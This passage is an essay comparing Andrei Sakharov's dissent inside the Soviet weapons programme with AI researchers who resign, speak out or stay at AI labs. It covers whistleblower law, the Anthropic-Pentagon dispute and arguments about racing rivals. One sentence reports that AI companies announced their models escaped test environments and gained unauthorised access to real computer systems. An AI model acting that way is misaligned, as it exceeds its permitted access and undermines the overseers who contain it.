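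The dissident Andrei Amalrik passed a copy to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of the Dutch newspaper *Het Parool*. According to Van Voren and Ostrovsky's *Smuggling Samizdat*, a traveller carried the first half of van het Reve's translation to Amsterdam, and van het Reve was able to read the rest over the telephone for several hours, apparently because the KGB had no censor who understood Dutch. *Het Parool* published the first half on 6 July. Van het Reve had also given a copy to Raymond Anderson of the *New York Times*, whose editor suspected a forgery. The suspicion was reasonable because the KGB, as Anderson recalled in KHPG's *Andrey Sakharov died 10 years ago* (2000), planted fake manuscripts on correspondents. The *Times* printed a summary on 11 July and the full text on 22 July.

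Sakharov had tried official channels first, with the missile defence article in 1967. With the 1968 essay, he addressed the leadership and the public at nearly the same time, and knowingly accepted the risk that it would be published abroad. By the time he sent a copy to Brezhnev, the essay had been in samizdat for weeks. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation gives a different order, describing him as turning to the public after he sent the essay to the leadership and met silence.

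Sakharov heard the news on a foreign radio station on 10 July and felt "the most profound feeling of satisfaction." The next morning he stopped at his office for the last time to tell Khariton, then flew to Moscow. Slavsky gave him the chance to state that the essay had appeared abroad without his permission and did not reflect his views, but Sakharov refused. In August the authorities withdrew his access to secret work. The following May, two months after his first wife died of cancer, the Lebedev Institute offered him a job as a senior scientist. Publishers printed more than 18 million copies of the essay in 1968 and 1969.

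In August 1969 Sakharov gave away his savings of 139,000 roubles, more than an ordinary worker would earn in a hundred years, mostly to a cancer hospital and the Red Cross. He came to see this as a mistake. A few months after the donation, he learned of a fund for the families of political prisoners and could afford only modest contributions.

### What he did with the secrets

There is no sign that Sakharov ever revealed a weapons secret. In the essay, he wrote about nuclear war in general terms, without giving design details or numbers of Soviet weapons. The people best placed to spot a leak did not accuse him of one. Slavsky called the essay "a dangerous muddle" and argued with its politics. Khariton and 39 other academicians denounced Sakharov in a 1973 letter in *Pravda*, reproduced in full in FAS's *The Responsibility of Scientists Under Conditions of Detente* (1973). The signatories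 accused him of distorting Soviet reality and serving hostile propaganda, without mentioning secrets.

In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that he considered himself bound for life by the promise of secrecy he had given in 1948. He kept it even when discussing his own past. *Dissident Genius and Countryman*, The Harvard Crimson's review of the memoirs, noted that he was intentionally vague on several subjects to protect state secrets. That vagueness may be one reason historians still argue about the Third Idea. When he spoke on missiles in 1987, he told his audience that he was relying on published material and might not know certain details.

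Sakharov kept secrets but still used his expertise. In 1987 he also said that existing designs met every military need and that engineers could judge most new versions without test explosions. Few people outside the weapons programme could have said this with authority, but it revealed nothing about how to build a bomb. He came closer to a sensitive subject in 1972, when he wrote that Soviet military spending exceeded 40 per cent of national income, which the government did not admit. But he gave no source, and the figure concerned the economy.

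### Press campaigns, the Nobel Prize and exile

Sakharov continued to send his appeals to the leadership before making them public. In March 1970 he, Medvedev and the physicist Valentin Turchin wrote to Brezhnev and two of his colleagues, warning that the lack of intellectual freedom was holding back Soviet science and the economy. None of the major scientists who had signed earlier appeals would join them. The three men asked for an answer within a month, got none, and released the letter in samizdat. By April the KGB had hidden microphones in Sakharov's flat. Later that year he helped to found a Human Rights Committee. In March 1971 he sent Brezhnev another memorandum, and waited fifteen months before giving it to foreign correspondents.

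Sakharov told a Swedish radio journalist that the Soviet system was state capitalism under a party monopoly. When the journalist asked why he kept protesting if he doubted that anything would change, he replied that a man may hope for nothing and still speak because he cannot remain silent. The press began attacking him after the interview, in the summer of 1973. One newspaper called him "A Supplier of Slander", and the academicians' letter followed in August.

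In 1975 the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Sakharov the Peace Prize for defending human rights as the only safe foundation for lasting peace. The Soviet authorities prevented him from collecting it. He called his Nobel lecture *Peace, Progress, Human Rights*, deliberately echoing the title of his 1968 essay but replacing "intellectual freedom" with "human rights". By then he was speaking out almost daily for individual prisoners.

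In December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Sakharov called for them to withdraw, and for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics if they stayed. On 22 January 1980 police stopped him in the street and took him to the prosecutor's office, where an official told him that he had lost all his state honours and would live in Gorky, an industrial city closed to foreigners. He refused to hand back the medals. A special flight took him and Bonner, his second wife, to Gorky the same day. He wrote that he did not need "a gilded cage" and asked for a public trial, but he never received one.

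The authorities forbade Sakharov to leave Gorky, meet foreigners or telephone them, and a policeman sat outside his door day and night. Officers jammed his radio, so he had to walk far from the house to hear foreign stations. In March 1981 a dental technician made him leave his bag outside the surgery, and the KGB took it. He lost scientific notes, fourteen months of diary and three notebooks of his memoirs, which he rewrote from memory.

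That same year, Sakharov published *The Responsibility of Scientists* (1981), a statement on the duties of his profession. He argued that scientists are "the one real worldwide community" because equations are valid on every continent. Their knowledge and the advantages of their jobs, he wrote, give them an unusually good understanding of the benefits and risks of new technology. They therefore share a responsibility to see that a hungry world gets the benefits, and they must also think about the dangers of uncontrolled progress, especially military uses. *Physics Today* printed the statement as *The social responsibility of scientists*, and its editors summed it up as a duty to inform the public fully about the effects of scientific developments.

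This reasoning applies to scientists who understand a danger, whether or not they helped create it. In an autobiographical note of March 1981, Sakharov admitted that questions about the usefulness of his actions always bothered him. He was inclined to think that only moral criteria, combined with free inquiry, could guide anyone through such problems.

His hunger strikes had more limited aims. In November 1981 he and Bonner stopped eating so that their daughter-in-law could join her husband in the United States, and the authorities gave way after sixteen days. In 1984 a court convicted Bonner of slandering the Soviet system and confined her to Gorky as well, which cut off the couple's main link with the outside world. She needed heart surgery, and between May 1984 and October 1985 Sakharov went on a series of hunger strikes to win permission for her to travel. Medical staff force-fed him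 repeatedly. According to von Hippel, Sakharov suffered three heart attacks under the strain. Bonner finally left for Boston, where surgeons gave her six bypasses in January 1986.

### What protected him

Others were punished much more harshly than Sakharov for doing much less. A driver from Dushanbe who mailed the 1968 essay to a friend got three years in a labour camp. That August, eight people sat down in Red Square to protest against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and police knocked out the front teeth of one of them, Viktor Fainberg. Sakharov telephoned Andropov on the demonstrators' behalf, and Andropov told him the sentences would probably not be harsh. A court sent several of them to camps or exile and committed Fainberg to a psychiatric prison, where a nurse told him, "You are suffering from a dissident way of thinking." Of Sakharov's two co-signers in 1970, Medvedev lost his job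 and Turchin had to leave the country, according to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three*. Yury Galanskov, one of the four young people Sakharov had defended in 1967, died in a camp in 1972.

Sakharov's work on the hydrogen bomb gave him some protection at home, since officials could hardly present one of the country's most decorated scientists as a nobody or a traitor. The Lebedev Institute kept him on its staff even in Gorky. His reputation abroad also helped protect him. When the press campaign against him began in 1973, the US National Academy of Sciences threatened to stop cooperating in scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, declared that scientists were "each other's keepers". Its president, Jeremy Stone, campaigned for Sakharov throughout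 the exile.

The best evidence that this pressure worked is a secret KGB document described in the New York Sun's *What Andropov Knew*. In it, Andropov concluded that Sakharov was guilty of treason and anti-Soviet agitation, but advised against a trial because it would take two or three months and the West would use the time for "vociferous anti-Soviet campaigns." He recommended moving Sakharov to a place closed to foreigners. Andropov's explanation is probably honest, since he had no reason to flatter Western scientists in a secret paper. Foreign support thus spared Sakharov a trial and perhaps a labour camp, but it also gave the KGB a reason to cut him off from foreigners.

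### The return and the missile defence argument

Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming leader who took power in 1985, telephoned Sakharov on 16 December 1986 and invited him back to Moscow. An account published by the Ukrainian rights group KHPG dates the Politburo's decision in principle to 1 December. That was a week before the dissident Anatoly Marchenko died in prison on 8 December after a hunger strike, although some people believed that the scandal over his death had forced Gorbachev to act.

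Missile defence was again blocking an arms agreement with the United States. The Soviet Union had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, in line with Sakharov's 1967 position, though Bonner acknowledged that no evidence connected his 1968 essay with the decision to negotiate. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down missiles partly from space. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to halve their strategic weapons. Gorbachev insisted on a package that made any cuts conditional on limits to missile defence, and Reagan refused.

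At a scientists' forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov argued that Gorbachev should stop making nuclear arms cuts conditional on limits to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, he called the programme a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. An enemy could destroy the space stations early in a war, or overwhelm the system with decoys and extra warheads. The system would also be largely unable to stop cruise missiles.

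Defenders of the package had a serious reply, which Sakharov set out himself. A defence too weak to stop the existing Soviet arsenal might stop a much smaller one, so the Soviet Union would take a risk by cutting its missiles first. Sakharov thought the American programme would lose its political support once disarmament began. If the Americans deployed it anyway, the Soviet Union could halt the cuts, build weapons against the space stations and replace its missiles in fixed silos with mobile ones. He thought it should switch to mobile missiles in any case, because vulnerable silos give both sides an incentive to strike first. He estimated that all this would cost about as much as continuing the arms race, so the Soviet Union would lose little by trying.

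Two prominent Soviet participants argued against him at length. *Pravda* reported his criticism of the American programme but left out his criticism of the Soviet position. On 26 February, less than two weeks after the forum, the Politburo decided to negotiate on medium-range missiles in Europe separately from everything else. That year Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated about 2,700 medium- and intermediate-range missiles.

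The evidence for Sakharov's influence is the timing and Gorbachev's book *Perestroika*, in which he wrote that discussions at the forum had impressed him and that he had taken its results to the Politburo. Von Hippel, who helped to organise the forum and presented Sakharov's proposal at the Kremlin, believes it helped, but he also names other influences. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, sent him a memo the day before the Politburo met, urging the same step on the basis of Western public opinion. A group of Soviet scientists under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already persuaded Gorbachev that he could counter the American system for a tenth of its cost.

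The idea was not Sakharov's alone either. Stone suggested it to him in his flat three days before the forum, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a transcript with some passages underlined. The underlined passages that von Hippel cites concern the balance of weapons and a possible trip abroad. The Politburo also did less than Sakharov had asked, since he wanted to free the strategic missiles from the package as well. He probably strengthened a case that Gorbachev's advisers were already making, but he is unlikely to have decided the matter.

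In the same speeches, he recognised that reform at home and disarmament abroad depended on each other, but he also said, less than five years before the Soviet Union broke up, that there was no chance it would collapse.

Sakharov brought a list of political prisoners to a meeting with Gorbachev in January 1988. Gorbachev warned him against moving too fast but had an aide take the list, and a year later Sakharov could say that most prisoners of conscience were free. In 1989 he won a seat in the new Congress of People's Deputies, where he fought to repeal the article of the constitution that guaranteed the Communist Party its leading role. He spoke for the repeal again shortly before he died of a heart attack on 14 December, and the article was repealed three months later.

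## The comparison with researchers inside AI programmes

Writers on AI seldom name Sakharov. They much more often cite J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime design of the first atomic bombs and lost his influence as a government adviser in 1954, after recommending against the hydrogen bomb. The Decoder reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, mentioned Oppenheimer when arguing that scientists should not scale AI up until they know whether they can control it. Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI’s Danger* focuses on how officials ignored Oppenheimer's calls for international regulation. Spicker, who trained as a physicist, looks to Leo Szilard, whose 1945 petition against bombing Japanese cities without warning was signed by 70 scientists on the American bomb project.

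In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) urged an audience that included many AI workers to study the different choices bomb scientists made. He had recently met a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. Asked why they worked there, the person said that in the meantime the job paid for a nice house and car.

Sakharov is less familiar to these audiences, but his case includes a wider range of approaches. Over twenty years he tried private advice, approved publication, appeals to ministers and finally open criticism, so we can compare how each worked. The technologies, however, differ a great deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy. Sakharov could oppose a test without opposing anything useful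 to civilians, whereas an AI researcher who wants to stop a more capable model may also be delaying a medical tool.

### What others have made of his example

Sakharov's admirers have often taken from his life whatever suited them. Rubinson's *What Would Sakharov Say?* (2024) describes how Americans on the left and right competed to use his name. In 1984, while Sakharov was in Gorky with almost no way to reply, the Andrei Sakharov Institute met at the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank at Stanford, and adopted the aim of promoting democratization in the Soviet Union. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and friend of Sakharov's, considered this a partisan use of his name and resigned from the institute's advisory board. Efrem Yankelevich, who represented Sakharov in the United States, thought the aim legitimate but admitted to "some confusion" about Sakharov's views on specific subjects.

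Drell once tried to tone down an open letter in which Sakharov seemed to endorse nuclear deterrence. In 1987 he tried to talk Sakharov and Bonner out of comparing Sakharov with Teller, but Sakharov went on doing so. In 2014 Drell helped to organise another Sakharov conference at Hoover. One speaker, Elizabeth Holmes, who later went to prison for fraud at her blood-testing company, Theranos, credited Sakharov with inspiring her.

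People arguing about AI may be similarly tempted to claim Sakharov's support. Those who want to build a dangerous system before a rival does can cite his belief in 1950 that parity would prevent a war, while those who want AI researchers to resign can cite his dissent in 1968, though he did not resign. Even Rubinson, after warning against speaking for Sakharov, finds it "fairly obvious" what Sakharov would have said about Holmes.

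### Standing and exit

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained his reasons in a post on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps improving itself. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

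Coxon offered a judgement about how the companies were behaving, and his experience gave it weight. His warning did not depend on a secret. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Sakharov's essay worked in much the same way and also gave away no secrets.

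Sakharov had far more authority inside his institution and could telephone the head of government, but Coxon could reach the public in an afternoon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 115 million views within days, whereas Sakharov's essay took about three months to reach a foreign newspaper. Views are a poor measure of persuasion, but Soviet-style censorship could not have kept the post from Coxon's former colleagues.

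The order of events also differs. Coxon announced his departure and his criticism together, while Sakharov published his criticism while still in the weapons programme and the authorities then removed him. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), is a closer parallel on this point because he publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed in his post. When an employer tolerates such statements, its staff have less reason to resign. This tolerance may also make the statements less alarming, because outsiders can reasonably wonder why someone who believes them stays in the job.

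A month after Coxon left, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that Robinson argued in an article in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. Like the five proposals Sakharov gave Kurchatov in 1958, his demand is one that an organisation could adopt while continuing its work.

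### The price of speaking

AI researchers in the United States have mostly risked money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity he risked at about $2 million, and AIWI, an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, put it at 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the clauses became public that May, OpenAI released former employees from them.

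Kokotajlo then joined other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing the "Right to Warn" letter. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and asked for protection from reprisals, anonymity for people who raise concerns and a culture of open criticism. The signatories' later careers have been very different from those of Soviet dissidents. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic. Sakharov could not move to a competing laboratory, because the state that exiled him ran every laboratory in the country.

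Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two of Sakharov's American contemporaries, may be a better historical match for these researchers. Both were senior government science advisers. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) describes how they wrote in *Scientific American* about the many ways an enemy could defeat missile defences with decoys. Their article appeared in 1968, the year after the Soviet leadership refused to let Sakharov publish on the same subject. It gave members of Congress the arguments they needed, and opinion in Congress shifted against the American missile defence system. Unlike Sakharov, Garwin and Bethe did not have to rely on samizdat and were not exiled.

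Bethe and Garwin had interests of their own, however. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, a reflection on a recent history of nuclear strategy, notes that they also had contracts with weapons makers, which later scientist-activists did not realise. He suggests watching who gets to define words like "stability" in the nuclear debate and "safety" in the AI one. Coxon partly answered the suspicion of self-interest when he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity became his to keep, and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up the equity is evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

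California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to responsible people in the company. This protection applies to staff who work on critical safety risks. Members of Congress have also proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. AIWI says both measures address concerns Kokotajlo helped to raise, but that his direct effect on policy is unknown.

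These measures mainly protect whistleblowing, which means reporting a hidden wrong or danger to someone able to act on it. SB 53 does not protect an employee who publishes an essay against the company's whole strategy, which is closer to what Sakharov did. Company policies also leave gaps. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that OpenAI's policy offers few specific guarantees. Most of OpenAI's staff work at will, so the company can easily dismiss them, which could cost them large future payouts. Staff complaints also go through the legal team that would have to defend the company against those complaints.

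### Who decides on use

Sakharov learned from Nedelin's joke in 1955 and Khrushchev's rebuke in 1961 that scientists made the weapons and politicians decided what to do with them. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay published by an investment firm, opens with an American version of this lesson from the film *Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he has blood on his own hands, and Truman answers that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it.

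In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute of this kind, in which the objector was a company. As the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised it, Anthropic's contract ruled out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without a human making the decision. Anthropic refused the Trump administration's demand to remove both restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

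In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said the company had never objected to particular operations. He also wrote about using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries". This aim goes further than the young Sakharov's argument for the bomb, which was based on parity between the two sides. Anthropic was helping to arm its government while withholding two uses of its AI, a power that Sakharov never had over his weapons, as he learned from the duplicate test of 1962.

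The Pentagon wanted permission for "all legal uses", which on its face excludes illegal surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* doubted that every legal kind of mass surveillance was acceptable, and did not trust this department to obey the law. OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and its head, Sam Altman, asked the more basic question of whether people would rather give more power to an elected government or to unelected companies. Khrushchev could not have made that argument, since no free election had put him in office.

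The post that quoted Altman, *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work* (2026), replied that Anthropic had only declined to provide a service and had not tried to stop the military from developing autonomous weapons itself. This distinction holds as long as the government can buy from another company or build its own system. If only one company had a model that could do the job, its refusal would amount to a veto over policy, and Altman's question would be much harder to answer.

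Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), apparently written by an OpenAI employee, called the conditions of the company's deal promising but warned that it was too soon to "declare victory", because the outcome would depend on the safeguards and monitoring that OpenAI built. The post also called Anthropic's possible designation terrible. A Soviet weapons designer could not have published such remarks about his own institution's contract and a government threat to its rival.

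### State-controlled programmes

AI researchers' situation most resembles Sakharov's where the state controls their work, because the state can also restrict their travel, classify the subject and prosecute researchers who criticise it. China is the obvious current example, even though private companies build many of its leading models. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised prominent Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

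Chinese scientists have official ways to be heard. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI at a study session. Some have also warned the public. In 2023 Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University joined senior figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But the statement criticised no government, so signing it required much less of them than the 1968 essay had required of Sakharov.

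Public silence is weak evidence that nobody inside a closed programme disagrees. Von Hippel remarks that Sakharov's efforts as an insider were "relatively invisible to the outside world". If a researcher in a Chinese state laboratory has objected to a project as Sakharov did in 1961 and 1962, foreigners may well not know.

Official channels sometimes achieve more than dissent. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, spent years in approved meetings with American scientists, where the arguments against missile defence circulated. Von Hippel partly credits these talks for the Soviet leadership's acceptance of the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Part of his evidence is a report that Millionshchikov drafted, and pride may have led him to overstate the talks' effect. Even so, Millionshchikov, a loyal official with foreign contacts, probably did more to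 bring about the limits than Sakharov, who had wanted much the same result in 1967. A Chinese scientist who hopes for limits on AI might find Millionshchikov the more practical model.

A democracy that took over AI development would create some of the same conditions. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to Stalin about the bomb before an arms race began. Churchill feared that Bohr might leak secrets and said he "ought to be confined".

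A 2025 proposal would give the staff of a centralised government AI project formal channels for dissent and whistleblowing. The American bomb project had an early version of such a dissent channel. In 1945 the director of its Chicago laboratory, Arthur Compton, let the physicist James Franck organise a study of the bomb's political effects and sent the result to the secretary of war. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race with the Soviet Union inevitable. The secretary's committee asked four senior scientists whether a demonstration could end the war as effectively as bombing a city, and they said it could not. Von Hippel points out that the committee did not ask them what the Soviet Union would conclude from the attack, which was the report's main concern.

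An objection can reach the top through a channel and still go unanswered. Designers of a new channel could require a written reply to the specific argument and assign the review to someone who does not run the project. Sakharov had no such reviewer in 1962, when the minister who heard his complaint also controlled the timing of the test.

### Staying or leaving

In *The Kolmogorov option*, Aaronson defended the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who chose differently from Sakharov. The essay is about living under an official ideology and does not discuss AI. Kolmogorov did not publicly criticise Stalin's terror, but he quietly protected Jewish colleagues and founded schools for gifted children. Aaronson argues that people who attack a ruling ideology one at a time are easily defeated, and that they may do better to protect a small area of honest work and wait until many can act together.

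Several readers disagreed. One found Sakharov's way "by far more laudable". Another pointed out that many people died because of Lysenko's false biology, so even a small chance of preventing those deaths might have justified the risk of speaking. A third would accept quiet collaboration only if it gave the regime no better tools of oppression. That condition matters most for AI, because a researcher who keeps quiet and goes on making models more capable adds to the danger they fear, whereas Kolmogorov could retreat into pure mathematics.

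One commenter made a similar case for waiting in a reply to *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges staff to quit. The commenter argued that a replacement would probably be almost as skilled and care far less about the risk, and that it would be better to stay until many employees could press for a pause together, since a strike now would only get people fired. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* disputes how much a worried insider can do in the meantime. It argues that every leading lab is trying to build superintelligence and selects strongly against research that does not help with that goal, and that even safety work can end up making models more efficient.

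Sakharov's career gives some support to both the case for staying and the case for leaving. His post allowed him to bring Adamskii's test ban proposal to a minister in 1963, which an outsider could not have done. He then stayed for five more years in case a crisis made his presence decisive, and nothing suggests that one did. The argument that anyone who leaves will be replaced looks correct about the weapons, because the Soviet Union lost Sakharov in 1968 and, by von Hippel's account, was soon on its way to 10,000 long-range warheads. But if the programme could manage without him, his leaving did little harm, and the main drawback of staying was that it delayed his public argument.

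An insider can also speak out without leaving. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński urge people who joined AI labs to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and who would privately prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), to say so openly. One commenter, apparently a lab employee, declined because they thought a ban was politically hopeless and likely to work badly, and they would rather advocate policies with a better chance. Others doubt that a few more researchers would add much when scientists as famous as Hinton already issue warnings. One possible reply draws on the article about missile defence that Sakharov tried to publish in 1967. As a Soviet weapons designer, he could have helped American opponents of missile defence in a way that no famous outsider could.

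The title of the post *OpenAI employees, now is the time to stop doing good work* suggests that employees could also stay and work badly. A commenter objected that if people sabotaged every employer they thought unethical, it would cause "great societal dysfunction". Sakharov did not do bad work on purpose, even on the fifty-megaton bomb he built for tests he had opposed. That is hard to admire, given how many victims he expected. But officials listened to him on technical questions because they trusted his work, and secret sabotage would have ended that trust.

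### The objection that dissent helps a rival

Critics of AI dissent often say that if American labs hold back, Chinese labs will overtake them. Sakharov faced a similar accusation in 1973, when forty academicians said he was serving hostile propaganda. The accusation had some basis, since Rubinson shows that some Americans took Sakharov's life as proof of the evils of Soviet communism, but there is no sign that he weakened Soviet defences.

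AI dissenters ask for more than Sakharov did in 1968, because many want their own side to slow down. Spicker, defending Anthropic's limits on military use, concedes that one-sided restraint has sometimes left a country worse off. He answers that this objection rests only on relative capability and leaves out the rules and mutual checks that allow rivals to survive what they build. Common Dreams' *No Manhattan Project AI* quotes a warning by two Cold War physicians, Bernard Lown and Evgeni Chazov: "When racing toward a precipice, it is progress to stop." Whether that settles the matter depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligent system. If nobody can, it hardly matters who builds one first, and stopping makes sense even alone, but if the winner could control it, coming second might be very dangerous.

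It also matters whether the rival is really racing. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American bomb project because he feared a Nazi bomb. He left in 1944, after intelligence showed that Germany had no serious programme, but hardly anyone followed him. In the late 1950s American planners expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, but by 1961 intelligence had found only four. Sakharov, however, later said that the race he joined in 1948 was real.

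Sakharov later preferred measures that did not depend on trusting the other side, such as the 1963 treaty and the reversible missile cuts he proposed in 1987. The objection applies less to an AI researcher who calls for a limit of that kind than to one who asks a single company or country to stop. But such a limit would be hard to verify, because a training run produces nothing like the fallout that made atmospheric tests easy to detect.
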